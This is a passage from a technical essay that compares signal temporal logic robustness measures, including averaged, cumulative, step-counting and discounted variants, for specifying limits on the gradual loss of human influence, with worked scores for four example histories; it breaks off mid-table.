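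Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, call this "locality", since a single moment determines the score. They also describe "masking", where the score reflects only the part of a formula that a trace satisfies least and hides how well it satisfies the rest. A minimum is a sensible summary when one bad moment does all the damage, as when an aircraft hits the ground. It is a poor summary of influence, unless people whose influence falls below the threshold can never regain it.

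A better formula removes some of the trouble. In the last row of the table, the short dip scores as well as the steady path, while both permanent losses score below zero. The slow decline does better than the sudden drop there only because it still has 0.1 left to lose at step 80. On its own, though, this formula would give the same 0.3 to a history in which influence collapsed to zero for 20 steps and then recovered. Adding a low floor with "and" fixes that:

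G₀₋₁₀₀ (h ≥ 0.2) ∧ G₀₋₈₀ F₀₋₂₀ (h ≥ 0.6)

The four histories now score 0.3 (steady path), 0.1 (short dip), −0.1 (slow decline) and −0.2 (sudden drop), which is a defensible order. But a dip to 0.3 scores 0.1 whether it lasts two steps or twenty. The score can change gradually with duration only if the logic has averaged or cumulative operators.

### Time robustness

Donzé and Maler also proposed a second measure, time robustness, which is how far events could shift in time before the verdict changes. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) defines it for signals that advance in steps. For a predicate at step t, we count how many further steps it keeps its present truth value, with a minus sign if the predicate is false. The rules for "not", "and" and "until" stay the same. Counting forwards gives the *right* time robustness, which covers events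 that arrive early, and counting backwards gives the *left* version, which covers delays. The paper proves the same kind of soundness theorem for both, and again the theorem doesn't determine the verdict when the robustness is zero.

The two kinds of robustness can disagree about which history is safer. Take the requirement that influence be at least 0.6 for the first 40 steps, G₀₋₄₀ (h ≥ 0.6):

| | Steady path | Slow decline | Short dip | Sudden drop |
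|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Right time robustness (steps) | unlimited | 20 | 9 | 9 |

The sudden drop has the same ordinary robustness as the steady path, because influence is still 0.9 at step 40. Time robustness accounts for the collapse just after the window. If everything happened ten steps earlier, the sudden drop would violate the requirement, while the slow decline would still meet it. Time robustness is therefore useful for scenarios whose order of events is clearer than their dates. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) describes a way to combine the two measures by counting a predicate as true only when it holds with a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.05, the slow decline has 10 steps to spare instead of 20, and the sudden drop still has 9.

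Time robustness also separates lasting violations from brief ones. Under G₀₋₁₀₀ (h ≥ 0.5), the short dip scores −1, because the predicate is false at step 50 and stays false for one more step. The slow decline and the sudden drop never return to 0.5, so they score minus infinity. This is much closer to how most people would rank the three. But the measure ignores depth, so a dip to 0.49 scores the same as an equally long dip to zero. It also reflects only the longest unbroken violation, so a hundred separate dips score no worse than the longest one alone.

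Both versions shift the whole signal. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) lets some predicates move earlier while others move later, which would suit a model in which the economy changes earlier than expected and the law changes later. For records of dated events, *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the dates could be wrong without changing the verdict. Suppose that a government must return emergency powers within 12 months of taking them, and that it takes them in month 3 and returns them in month 13. It meets the deadline by 3 + 12 − 13 = 2 months, and the verdict that it complied holds as long as the errors in the two dates add up to less than 2 months.

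### Comparing influence with its own past

A floor on h doesn't depend on where influence started, and no single predicate can compare h at two different times. One solution is to compute a new signal before writing the formula, such as D(t) = h(t) − h(t − 20), the change over the last 20 steps. Then G₂₀₋₁₀₀ (D ≥ −0.05) limits the loss over any 20 steps to 0.05.

The other solution extends the logic. Brim, Vejpustek and colleagues (2013), in *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic*, work with an operator, written as a star, that stores the current value of a signal for later use. Their example \*F₀₋₅ (x ≥ x\* + 8) means that x rises by at least 8 within five time units, where x\* is the stored value. The limit on losses becomes

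G₀₋₈₀ \*G₁₋₂₀ (h ≥ h\* − 0.05)

At every step up to 80, the star stores the current influence, and the inner "always" compares the next 20 values with it.

| Version | Steady path | Slow decline | Short dip | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference signal | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.55 | −0.45 |
| Stored value | 0.025 | −0.025 | −0.275 | −0.225 |

Both versions detect the slow decline, which loses 0.1 in 20 steps. The stored-value scores are half as large because Brim and colleagues let a disturbance move both values in the comparison, so each has to move only half as far. The score can still greatly understate how far a trace is from compliance. The five consecutive windows between step 0 and step 100 allow a total loss of 0.25, and the slow decline loses 0.5. To comply, the trace would have to start 0.125 lower and end 0.125 higher, or move by more than that at one end. Its distance from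 compliance is therefore five times the 0.025 that the rules return. Fainekos and Pappas show that robustness can understate this distance but never overstate it, so its guarantees remain valid.

The two versions are not equivalent. If influence alternates between ten steps at 0.9 and ten at 0.5, it repeats itself every 20 steps, so D is always 0 and the first version misses losses of 0.4 that the second catches. A stored value can also come from a date that nobody knows in advance. If e marks the declaration of an emergency, then

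G₀₋₅₀ (e → \*F₀₋₂₀ G₀₋₃₀ (h ≥ h\* − 0.05))

requires influence to return, within 20 steps and for at least 30 more, to within 0.05 of its level at the declaration. If the emergency begins at step 49, the short dip passes and the sudden drop fails.

Storing values makes checking slower, because an algorithm has to consider every moment at which the formula might store one. *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators (STL\*)* (Ghorbel and Prabhu, 2024) reports taking about 17 minutes to compute robustness for a trace of 10,000 samples and a formula with two stored values, one nested inside the other. A century of monthly influence figures has only 1,200 samples, so computing time is no obstacle here.

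### A slower decline escapes any fixed window

No limit on the loss per window catches every decline. Fix any window of w steps and any tolerance δ > 0, however strict. Choose a final level m as close to zero as you like, and let influence fall in a straight line:

h(t) = 0.9 − (δ/2w)·t until it reaches m, and m for ever after

This history loses at most w · δ/(2w) = δ/2 over any w steps, so it always satisfies the limit, but it still falls to m after 2w(0.9 − m)/δ steps. With w = 20, δ = 0.05 and m = 0.1, influence falls by 0.00125 per step and reaches 0.1 at step 640. If a step is a month, people lose eight ninths of their influence in about 53 years.

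The robustness value doesn't reveal a slow decline either. A decline of r per step loses rw in each window, so its margin under the difference version is δ − rw. The slower the decline, the closer its score is to δ, the score of the steady path. Using several windows at once doesn't help, because a decline can be slow enough to pass the test for every window in any finite list.

The argument depends on fixing the limit first and choosing the decline afterwards. If only a known period matters, a strict enough tolerance can bound the total loss. To keep the loss over 640 steps within 0.2, each of the 32 windows could allow only 0.00625. But with measurement errors near the 0.1 of the audit example, such a limit would constantly raise false alarms. Longer windows work better because they give a real decline more time to stand out from the noise. Analysing the signal by frequency also requires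 a long record. *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* (Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli, 2026) proposes a logic for signal shapes, such as oscillations, that are awkward to describe in STL. It notes that the frequency resolution is one divided by the length of the record, so 100 steps of data cannot distinguish cycles much longer than 100 steps from a constant level.

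The argument does not apply to a formula that compares influence with its starting value. The formula \*G (h ≥ h\* − 0.2) stores the value of influence at step 0 and rejects any history that falls more than 0.2 below it, at whatever speed. For a history that starts at 0.9, this is a floor of 0.7. It is probably the best single STL requirement against gradual loss, but like any other floor, it ranks histories by their lowest value. It also needs a fixed baseline. If each new government or review board resets h\* to the current level, the formula again becomes a limit on loss per window.

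### Early warning and the search for bad histories

Even a crude margin provides information that a yes-or-no verdict does not. With a floor of 0.35, the verdict on the slow decline is "yes" at every step, but the margin shrinks from 0.55 at the start to 0.30 at step 50. At that rate of 0.005 per step, the margin would reach zero in another 60 steps. This forecast is wrong, because the decline stops at step 100 with a margin of 0.05, but it would give people a reason to investigate long before then. The sudden drop gives no such warning, because its margin falls from 0.55 at step 49 to 0.05 at step 50.

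The main use of robustness in engineering is falsification, the search for inputs that make a model break a requirement. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015) explain in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* that yes-or-no verdicts can't guide this search, because a run that barely passes and a run that passes easily both return "true". With robustness, the search can try variations on whichever run came closest to failing. It only needs to run the model, without access to its equations. In a model of human influence, the inputs might be the speed at which firms automate and the taxes a government sets. If a run scores below zero, soundness guarantees that it violates the requirement in the model. A violation may exist even if the search finds none. The same method can look for policies under which influence stays high, by falsifying the negation of a requirement.

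The minimum can also hamper this search because, as Mehdipour and colleagues point out, changes that don't affect the worst moment give an optimizer no guidance. The search ranks a run in which influence falls permanently to 0.4 no higher than one in which it touches 0.4 once, although the first may be far closer to a disaster.

Falsification can also test the specification itself. Let W be the difference version of the limit of 0.05 per 20 steps. To test whether W is enough to protect the floor, we can search for a run that falsifies W → G (h ≥ 0.35) over 640 steps. The robustness of an implication is the larger of the negated robustness of its first part and the robustness of its second part. The 640-step decline to 0.1 satisfies W with a margin of 0.025 and misses the floor by 0.25, so the implication's robustness is max(−0.025, −0.25) = −0.025. If the model can produce such a decline,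 a search may find it before anyone relies on W.

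## Averaged and cumulative versions of signal temporal logic

Ordinary robustness ignores how long influence stays low because "always" takes the minimum over all steps. A plain average uses every step, but it can be positive even if the margin was negative at some of them. Several extensions of STL try to account for duration while keeping the link between the score and the verdict. None of them was designed for human influence, so the scores for the four histories below are again illustrations.

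### The plain time average

| Average over steps 0 to 100 | Steady path | Slow decline | Short dip | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.900 | 0.650 | 0.888 | 0.648 |
| h² | 0.810 | 0.444 | 0.796 | 0.482 |

In the first row, the short dip scores almost as well as the steady path, and both permanent losses score much worse. This ranking is better than the one the minimum gives. But an average ignores the order of events. If influence rose steadily from 0.4 to 0.9, the average would also be 0.650, even though people would end the period in a far better position.

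Early influence can therefore offset later loss. If the average must be at least 0.6 over these 101 steps, a history with full influence through step 60 and none afterwards meets the requirement, with an average of 0.604.

The ranking by average also depends on the scale. The slow decline scores slightly higher than the sudden drop when we average h, but clearly lower when we average h². Squaring favours time spent near the top of the scale, and the sudden drop spends 50 steps at 0.9. Squaring is a plausible choice, since Heitzig and Potham's power measure with ζ = 2 squares each capability before adding them up. The minimum doesn't have this problem, because the lowest value stays lowest on any increasing scale.

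### AvSTL: averaging the worst value so far

Akazaki and Hasuo add averaged temporal operators to STL and call the result AvSTL. It is a logic for continuous time, so we let each value of h last until the next step. The averaged "always", written Ḡ, has the value

Ḡ₀₋b φ = (1/b) ∫₀ᵇ ρ(G₀₋τ φ) dτ

The averaged "always" finds the worst margin between 0 and τ for each time τ up to b, then averages these worst margins. The averaged "eventually", F̄, does the same with the best margin so far. It is a special case of an averaged "until", and Eberhart and Sprunger also give the formula for that operator in *Hybrid System Falsification and Reinforcement Learning*. The averaged "always" is instead a special case of an averaged "release". Under "release", one condition must hold until another lifts the requirement, and "always" is the case in which nothing ever lifts it.

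AvSTL returns two numbers instead of one. The positive robustness starts from max(0, margin) at each moment, and the negative robustness starts from min(0, margin).

| Ḡ₀₋₁₀₀ (h ≥ 0.35) | Steady path | Slow decline | Short dip | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.30 |
| Negative | 0 | 0 | −0.025 | 0 |

The short dip still comes last. Its margin is 0.55 until step 50, when it falls to −0.05. Influence recovers two steps later, but the worst margin so far remains −0.05 until step 100. Recovery does not raise the score under the averaged "always", so the dip scores the same as a permanent fall in influence to 0.3 at step 50.

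The averaged "always" also penalises late harm less than early harm. If the sudden drop happened at step 90 instead of step 50, the score would rise from 0.30 to 0.50. This suits Akazaki and Hasuo's purpose, which is to express "for as long as possible". For example, a car that has just shifted into first gear should stay there for 50 milliseconds, and preferably longer, to reduce wear. The score combines the two kinds of robustness from the previous section. If we plot, for each margin c, how long influence keeps at least that margin, the area under the curve is, roughly speaking, the averaged "always" before division by the length of the window.

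The averaged "eventually" is more useful here. Akazaki and Hasuo's example is an airbag that must open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. Ordinary robustness treats an airbag that opens after 1 millisecond the same as one that opens after 9.99. If an open airbag counts as a margin of 1, F̄₀₋₁₀ gives them 0.9 and 0.001. We can put the same preference for speed into the earlier requirement that influence return to 0.6 within 20 steps:

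| G₀₋₈₀ F̄₀₋₂₀ (h ≥ 0.6) | Steady path | Slow decline | Short dip | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.3 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Negative | 0 | −0.1 | −0.03 | −0.2 |

The worst starting point for the short dip is step 50. Over the next 20 steps, the best margin so far is −0.3 for two steps and 0.3 for the other 18, which gives a positive score of 0.27. If the dip lasted 15 steps, the positive score would be 0.075. With the ordinary "eventually", both dips would score 0.3. In this version, the score changes gradually with the length of a lapse and ranks the four histories sensibly.

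### Why AvSTL keeps two scores

If AvSTL added the two scores, gains and losses would cancel. With a floor of 0.35, the short dip would score 0.275 − 0.025 = 0.25, which is positive even though the history breaks the floor. Akazaki and Hasuo keep the scores separate because, after cancellation, the sign no longer proves that a trace satisfies the formula.

*Average space robustness*, a simpler scheme for signals that advance in steps, has this problem. The path with the short dip has an average margin of 0.54 above the floor of 0.35, almost as good as the steady path's 0.55. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) replaces the minimum in "always" with a linear expression, which makes the score easier to optimise. Mehdipour and colleagues object that a positive score then doesn't guarantee that the signal satisfies the specification,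 so a controller needs extra constraints.

Separation solves only part of the problem for "always". The short dip's positive score of 0.275 shows that influence stayed above the floor for some time from the start, but not that it stayed there until step 100. Akazaki and Hasuo therefore use an ordinary "always" for the period that must be safe and an averaged one for the time after it:

G₀₋₄₀ (h ≥ 0.6) ∧ Ḡ₄₀₋₁₀₀ (h ≥ 0.6)

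They prove that if such a combination has a positive score, the ordinary requirement holds for the first 40 steps. The steady path scores 0.3 and the sudden drop 0.05, whereas both score 0.3 under ordinary robustness over the first 40 steps. For "eventually", a positive averaged score is enough by itself, because the best margin so far can only become positive if the event happens.

### Does averaging help a search?

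Akazaki and Hasuo tested AvSTL on falsification, using a standard model of a car's automatic transmission. They ran the same search program with ordinary STL formulas and with averaged refinements of them, allowing at most 1,000 simulations per trial.

| What the search had to find | Successes with STL | Successes with AvSTL |
|---|---|---|
| Engine speed below 2,000 rpm for 40 seconds | 32 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
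| Fourth gear within 4 seconds | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| A gear change less than 0.8 seconds after the last one | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Speed above 85 km/h within 10 seconds, engine below 4,500 rpm | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The largest improvements came in problems about gears. A gear is either engaged or not, so ordinary robustness has no intermediate values to guide the search, while an averaged score also reflects when the gear changes. Many facts about institutions are also binary, such as whether a law is in force. A model in which parliament loses its veto in year 30 is closer to an early loss than one in which parliament never loses it. The averaging adds little computing time. The algorithm's running time grows linearly with the length of the record, as long as the formula doesn't nest one averaged operator inside another.

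### Adding up the margins

Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues (2019), in *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics*, add margins up instead of averaging them. Their *cumulative robustness* also keeps positive and negative parts separate. For "eventually", the positive part is

ρ⁺(F_I φ, t) = the sum of ρ⁺(φ, t′) over all steps t′ in I

where ρ⁺ of a predicate is its margin if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In their example, two signals have to enter the range between 1 and 3 within ten steps. Both reach a best margin of 1, so ordinary robustness can't tell them apart, but one stays in the range longer and gets 7.5 instead of 2.5.

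For influence, the sum is most informative when the formula describes the harm. Take F₀₋₁₀₀ (h < 0.5), "influence falls below 0.5 at some point". Its positive cumulative robustness is the total shortfall below 0.5:

| F (h < 0.5) | Steady path | Slow decline | Short dip | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robustness, to step 100 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cumulative, to step 100 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.4 | 5.1 |
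| Cumulative, to step 200 | 0 | 11.05 | 0.4 | 15.1 |

The short dip is the worst case of harm under ordinary robustness but the mildest under the cumulative score, where the gap widens as the permanent losses continue. Influence above 0.5 earns no credit, so a good century cannot offset a bad one. But if we raised the threshold to 0.9, influence would never exceed it in any of the histories, so the total shortfall would rank them exactly as the plain average does.

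We can't turn this into a requirement by putting "not" in front of it. Haghighi and colleagues change "eventually" and "until" but keep the minimum in "always", so "never below 0.5" and "not eventually below 0.5" get different scores. They rule out the second form and tell users to write "always" instead. But an "always" formula doesn't add anything up, so anyone who wants to limit the total shortfall has to minimise it as an objective separate from the requirement.

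They prove that the positive score is above zero exactly when ordinary robustness is. The negative score has no such guarantee. Because all failing runs have a positive score of zero, an optimiser cannot use that score to improve them. Their algorithm therefore uses ordinary robustness to find a run that satisfies the formula, then increases the cumulative score, and finally reduces the control cost while keeping the score positive.

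In simulations, two vehicles steered by the cumulative score reached their destinations sooner and stayed there longer than vehicles steered by ordinary robustness. Computing the paths took 18.3 seconds with the cumulative score and 13.4 with ordinary robustness. Another test required a simple system to keep returning to each of two regions within four steps. When Haghighi and colleagues added random disturbances, the plan based on cumulative robustness met the requirement 44.9 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent for the plan based on ordinary robustness. This is probably because a system that stays well inside a region is harder to knock out of it than one that only touches the edge. But the test involved one small system, and Haghighi and colleagues present the result only as a sign of potential.

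### Two kinds of mean

Mehdipour and colleagues do change "always". They extend *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), which covers signals that advance in steps, to continuous time. Their score η always lies between −1 and 1. If we rescale influence to that range as 2h − 1, the score of the predicate h ≥ c is simply h − c. The score of "always" then depends on whether the margin is ever zero or negative:

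- If it is, η is the ordinary average of the negative margins, with every positive margin counted as 0.
- If it isn't, η is the geometric mean of (1 + margin), minus 1.

The rule for "eventually" is the reverse, and takes an ordinary average of the positive margins if there are any. The geometric mean is the exponential of the average logarithm, and uneven values lower it. Mehdipour and colleagues use it for "always" because a requirement that must always hold should score well only if every moment is comfortably safe.

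| "Always" over steps 0 to 100 | Steady path | Slow decline | Short dip | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.29 | −0.001 | 0.28 |
| h ≥ 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.01 | −0.004 | −0.05 |

Both permanent losses have an average margin of about 0.30 above the lower floor, but the sudden drop is more uneven and scores slightly less. With the floor at 0.5, the score of each of the three failing histories is the negative of its total shortfall divided by the length of the period. So, unlike cumulative robustness, this version makes duration and depth count within "always". It also satisfies the usual laws of logic, so "always" and "not eventually not" have the same score.

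The sign of the score again reliably shows whether the requirement is satisfied, but its size no longer guarantees, as it does in Fainekos and Pappas's version, that the verdict would survive any smaller measurement error. With a floor of 0.29, the short dip satisfies the requirement and scores 0.60. If influence during the dip were just over 0.01 lower, the history would fail, with a score very close to zero. Anyone who needs the guarantee can compute ordinary robustness as well.

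Mehdipour and colleagues tested falsification on a transmission model with limits on engine speed and road speed. The search with the new score took 27 seconds on average to find a failing run, compared with 23 seconds for ordinary robustness, but it went on to find a more severe failure. The ordinary search chose its final run only by how far it exceeded the engine limit at its worst moment, while the new score counted every violation of both limits. In a model of society, the more severe failure would often be more informative, since it could show the economy and politics failing together.

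### Counting the steps

*Cumulative-Time STL*, by Chen and colleagues, keeps the existing operators and adds one that counts time steps. The formula C_I^τ φ holds if φ is true for at least τ steps in the interval I, whether or not they are consecutive. To cap the number of steps at which φ is true, we require a minimum number at which it is false. For example, "h is below 0.5 for at most 5 of these 101 steps" becomes C₀₋₁₀₀^96 (h ≥ 0.5).

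| Number of steps from 0 to 100 with | Steady path | Slow decline | Short dip | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0.8 | 101 | 21 | 99 | 50 |
| h ≥ 0.5 | 101 | 81 | 99 | 50 |
| h ≥ 0.35 | 101 | 101 | 99 | 101 |

Counting bad steps distinguishes a two-step lapse from a lasting loss, but the ranking depends on the threshold below which a step counts as bad. At 0.8, the slow decline has more bad steps than the sudden drop. At 0.5 it has fewer, and at 0.35 only the short dip has any.

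The robustness of C_I^τ φ is the τ-th largest robustness of φ in the interval. For C₀₋₁₀₀^90 (h ≥ 0.5), we sort the 101 margins from largest to smallest and take the ninetieth. The steady path and the short dip score 0.4, the slow decline −0.045 and the sudden drop −0.1. The operator is the same as "eventually" when τ = 1 and "always" when τ = 101.

This rule agrees with ordinary STL. "At least two of a, b and c" means (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c), and the largest of the three pairwise minimums is the second-largest value. For signals that advance in steps, STL can also express requirements on accumulated time, because a long enough "or" can list every way of choosing the good steps. Chen and colleagues' claim that STL cannot express such requirements is therefore too strong for these signals. In practice, though, the new operator is needed, because requiring 50 good steps out of 101 would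 take about 2 × 10²⁹ alternatives.

This logic keeps the guarantee that average-based robustness loses, because its robustness is always one of the margins in the interval. Chen and colleagues prove that no disturbance smaller than the score can change the verdict. The choice of scale doesn't affect the verdict either, as long as we convert the threshold along with h. However, the operator doesn't account for how far influence falls. In the example with τ = 90, influence could fall to zero for 11 steps without changing the score.

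Their main example shows how engineers deal with this. A standard for connecting generators to the power grid, IEEE 1547-2018, limits overvoltage in any one-minute window:

| Voltage, relative to the normal peak | Total time allowed per minute |
|---|---|
| Above 2.0 | none |
| Above 1.7 | 1.6 milliseconds |
| Above 1.4 | 3 milliseconds |
| Above 1.3 | 16 milliseconds |

The more extreme the voltage, the less time the standard allows, and one level is forbidden outright. A similar staircase for influence could be

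G₀₋₁₀₀ (h ≥ 0.2) ∧ C₀₋₁₀₀^96 (h ≥ 0.35) ∧ C₀₋₁₀₀^86 (h ≥ 0.5)

Influence must never fall below 0.2, and it can be below 0.35 for at most 5 steps and below 0.5 for at most 15. The steady path scores 0.4, the short dip 0.1, the slow decline −0.025 and the sudden drop −0.1. The levels are still arbitrary, but people can debate them one at a time, which is harder to do with the weights implicit in an average.

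Chen and colleagues tried the logic on a simulated microgrid and on an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. For the pancreas, blood glucose had to be in the normal range for at least 70 per cent of a day, too low for less than 4 per cent, and too high for less than 25 per cent, or 360 minutes. In one simulated day, the patient had high glucose for three periods of 170, 130 and 80 minutes. The first two totalled only 300 minutes, so the monitor reported a violation during the third, at about 20:55. This pattern, in which each episode is tolerable but the total is not, is the one that matters for gradual loss of human influence.

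They also measured whether a monitor that reads the data as it arrives could save time by stopping simulations early. On 100 one-minute runs of the microgrid, it stopped 92 early and cut the simulation time for the full standard from 5,370 to 2,975 seconds. The monitor itself took 200 seconds. The pancreas simulations were so fast that monitoring the three glucose limits took 92 seconds in total and saved only about 1.5 seconds of simulation time. Most of the benefit comes from detecting failures. When a grid signal met the standard, the monitor could confirm this only near the end of the minute, because a few milliseconds of overvoltage could still have violated it.

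### When an average is the right summary

Sometimes even the plain average is what we want. Suppose a city takes the same number of planning decisions every month, and h(t) is the share that follows the residents' wishes. Then an average of 0.65 means that the residents got their way in 65 per cent of decisions. The scale of h is no longer arbitrary, because squaring h would destroy this meaning. The slow decline and the sudden drop are about equally bad up to step 100, since the residents lost about the same number of decisions in both.

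Averages are also less sensitive to noise. Suppose each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. On the steady path, where true influence stays at 0.9, the lowest of 101 readings will typically be about 0.77, while the error of the average will be about 0.005.

The planning example relies on conditions that may not hold for a whole society. The decisions have to matter equally, and a gain at one time has to make up for a loss at another, which is doubtful if different generations are involved. Most importantly, losing influence now must not make it harder to regain later. According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, this last condition fails. People use votes, strikes and purchases both to get what they want today and to protect their ability to vote, strike and buy in the future, but an average counts only the first use.

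A floor limits such trades but still allows large ones. If influence must never fall below 0.35 and must average at least 0.6 over steps 0 to 100, people could have an influence of 0.9 for the first 46 steps and 0.35 for the remaining 55.

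## Discounted temporal logics: how the weight given to later losses matters

An average over 101 steps gives every step the same weight and leaves out everything after the last one. Discounting avoids this sudden cut-off by making each step count slightly less than the one before, so even an infinite history can have a finite total. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) added discounting to LTL to deal with delays. The ordinary "eventually" operator doesn't account for how long a response takes, and a deadline would draw an arbitrary line between "near" and "far". With discounting, a response loses a little value with every step of waiting.

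Discounting also gives less weight to distant losses of human influence, which is awkward because slow erosion causes most of its damage late. The scores for h below are again illustrations.

### LTL with discounting

A discounting function η gives each step a weight between 0 and 1. The weights must fall at every step and tend to 0. The most common choice is exponential, η(t) = λ^t, but 1/(t + 1) also qualifies. The logic keeps all the operators of LTL and adds a discounted "until", U_η, for each discounting function. Every formula has a value between 0 and 1:

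| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| atom | 1 if true now and 0 if false, or a measured value such as h |
| ¬φ | 1 minus the value of φ |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| φ U_η ψ | for each step i, take the smallest of η(i) times the value of ψ at i and all the products η(j) times the value of φ at j, for j < i; then take the largest result |

"Discounted eventually", F_λ φ, abbreviates true U_λ φ. The weights on "true" before step t are all larger than λ^t, so they never determine the minimum, and the value is simply the largest λ^t · φ(t). "Discounted always", G_λ h, abbreviates ¬F_λ ¬h. The value of ¬h at step t is 1 − h(t), so F_λ ¬h is the largest λ^t(1 − h(t)). Subtracting that from 1 gives

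G_λ h = inf over t of 1 − λ^t(1 − h(t))

where "inf", the infimum, is the minimum if there is one, and otherwise the limit that the values approach from above. In words, we take the shortfall from full influence at each step, multiply it by that step's weight, and subtract the largest result from 1.

With a yes-or-no predicate, the score measures how long the requirement holds. If the first violation comes at step i, G_λ (h ≥ 0.5) equals 1 − λ^i. For λ = 0.99, the slow decline scores 0.557 because it first falls below 0.5 at step 81. The short dip and the sudden drop both first fall below 0.5 at step 50, so both score 0.395.

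### Discounting without adding up

A single step determines the value of G_λ h, just as a single step determines ordinary robustness. A discounted sum uses every step instead:

S = (1 − λ) · (h(0) + λh(1) + λ²h(2) + …)

The factor 1 − λ normalises the sum, so a history with constant influence has that constant as its score. Almagor and colleagues' logic lets a formula mix discounted and undiscounted operators, which is useful here. They contrast it with a version of discounted LTL that Mandrali proposed in 2012. Mandrali's version uses discounted sums and discounts every temporal operator, so it can't express an ordinary "eventually".

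| | λ | Steady path | Slow decline | Short dip | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted always | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.776 | 0.576 | 0.637 |
| | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.457 | 0.334 | 0.429 |
| Discounted sum | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.806 | 0.895 | 0.862 |
| | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.586 | 0.893 | 0.597 |
| | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.424 | 0.899 | 0.424 |

With λ = 0.95, "discounted always" gives all four histories the same score. In the slow decline, the shortfall grows from 0.1 to 0.6, but the weights fall faster, so by step 100 the weighted shortfall is only 0.004. With λ = 0.99, the weighted shortfall peaks at 0.224 around step 80, so the slow decline scores 0.776. The short dip then ranks last, as it does under the plain minimum.

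The discounted sum ranks the histories better. The short dip scores close to the steady path, and both permanent losses score lower. At λ = 0.95, the slow decline scores below the sudden drop because its losses begin at step 1 instead of step 50. Still, 0.806 is a high score for a history in which influence settles at 0.4, as it reflects only 19 per cent of the eventual loss.

### Losses beyond the horizon

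Even a total loss of influence at step t costs at most λ^t under "discounted always". All four histories already have a shortfall of 0.1 at step 0. Once λ^t is below 0.1, therefore, nothing that happens can affect the score:

| λ | Weight halves every | A total loss has no effect from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 steps | step 45 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | step 230 |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | step 2,302 |

The short dip and the sudden drop both begin at step 50, so neither affects the score at λ = 0.95. At λ = 0.99, a history in which people permanently lose all influence at step 230 would still score 0.9.

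A slow enough decline also fails to lower the score, even if it starts immediately. Suppose influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.001 per step until it reaches zero at step 900. At λ = 0.99, the weighted shortfall is 0.1 at step 0 and shrinks at every step after that, so this history also scores 0.9. Its discounted sum is 0.801, slightly higher than the 0.800 for a history in which influence stays at 0.8 forever, although very few people would prefer the history that ends with no influence.

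Discounting understates an abrupt loss only if the loss comes late. Slow erosion always produces its largest losses late, so discounting by distance in the future gives those losses less weight. The score also depends on when people compute it. If they evaluate the slow decline at step 100, with that step as the new step 0, both measures give 0.4 for any λ. By then they have already lost much of the influence they would need to respond.

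### Choosing λ

One can interpret λ as a belief about how long the history will last. If the history has a probability of 1 − λ of ending at each step for some unrelated reason, the discounted sum is the expected level of influence when it ends. With monthly steps, λ = 0.99 amounts to an 11 per cent chance each year that nothing afterwards will matter, which is hard to defend in a requirement meant to protect people for a century. The length of a step matters as much as λ itself, since a factor of 0.99 per year corresponds to about 0.9992 per month.

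Setting λ close to 1 fixes the discounted sum on these examples, but no fixed λ solves the problem in general. At λ = 0.999, both permanent losses score 0.424 under the sum, close to their long-run average of 0.4. "Discounted always" instead approaches the plain minimum, so it still ranks the short dip last. At the same λ, a decline ten times slower than the last example, 0.0001 per step down to zero, again scores 0.9 under "discounted always" and 0.800 under the sum.

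Almagor and colleagues also let the discounting tend to a value other than 0. They describe discounting towards 0 as pessimism about the future, or at least impatience, and discounting towards ½ as ambivalence. Negation reverses this for "always", so G_λ h is optimistic and treats distant steps as if people had full influence. If distant steps tend to a chosen value w instead, the score becomes the infimum of λ^t h(t) + (1 − λ^t)w. With w = ½ and λ = 0.99, the steady path scores 0.5, the slow decline 0.463, the sudden drop 0.439 and the short dip 0.379. This removes the optimism, but differences at distant steps still have little effect. At step 500, the gap between an influence of 0.9 and none changes the expression by only 0.006.

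A third option is to look backwards, using past operators such as a discounted "since" that gives recent events more weight than old ones. At a review in step 100, a backward-looking "discounted always" with λ = 0.95 gives 0.9 for the steady path and the short dip and 0.4 for both permanent losses, which is a sensible result for a review. But discounted memory is a poor baseline. Suppose the reviewers compare present influence with the best past level, discounted at λ = 0.99. After the sudden drop, the discounted best level is 0.54, well above the present 0.4. In the slow decline it is only 0.41, so the loss is hard to notice, because the high levels are by then too old to count for much.

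### Discounting the wait for recovery

It seems better to discount only the delay before influence recovers. In the formula G F_λ h, the outer operator G is an ordinary "always", so every step counts fully, however distant. The inner operator F_λ, "discounted eventually", reduces each level of influence still to come for every step people have to wait for it, then takes the highest result.

| G F_λ h | Steady path | Slow decline | Short dip | Sudden drop |
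|---|---|---|---|---|
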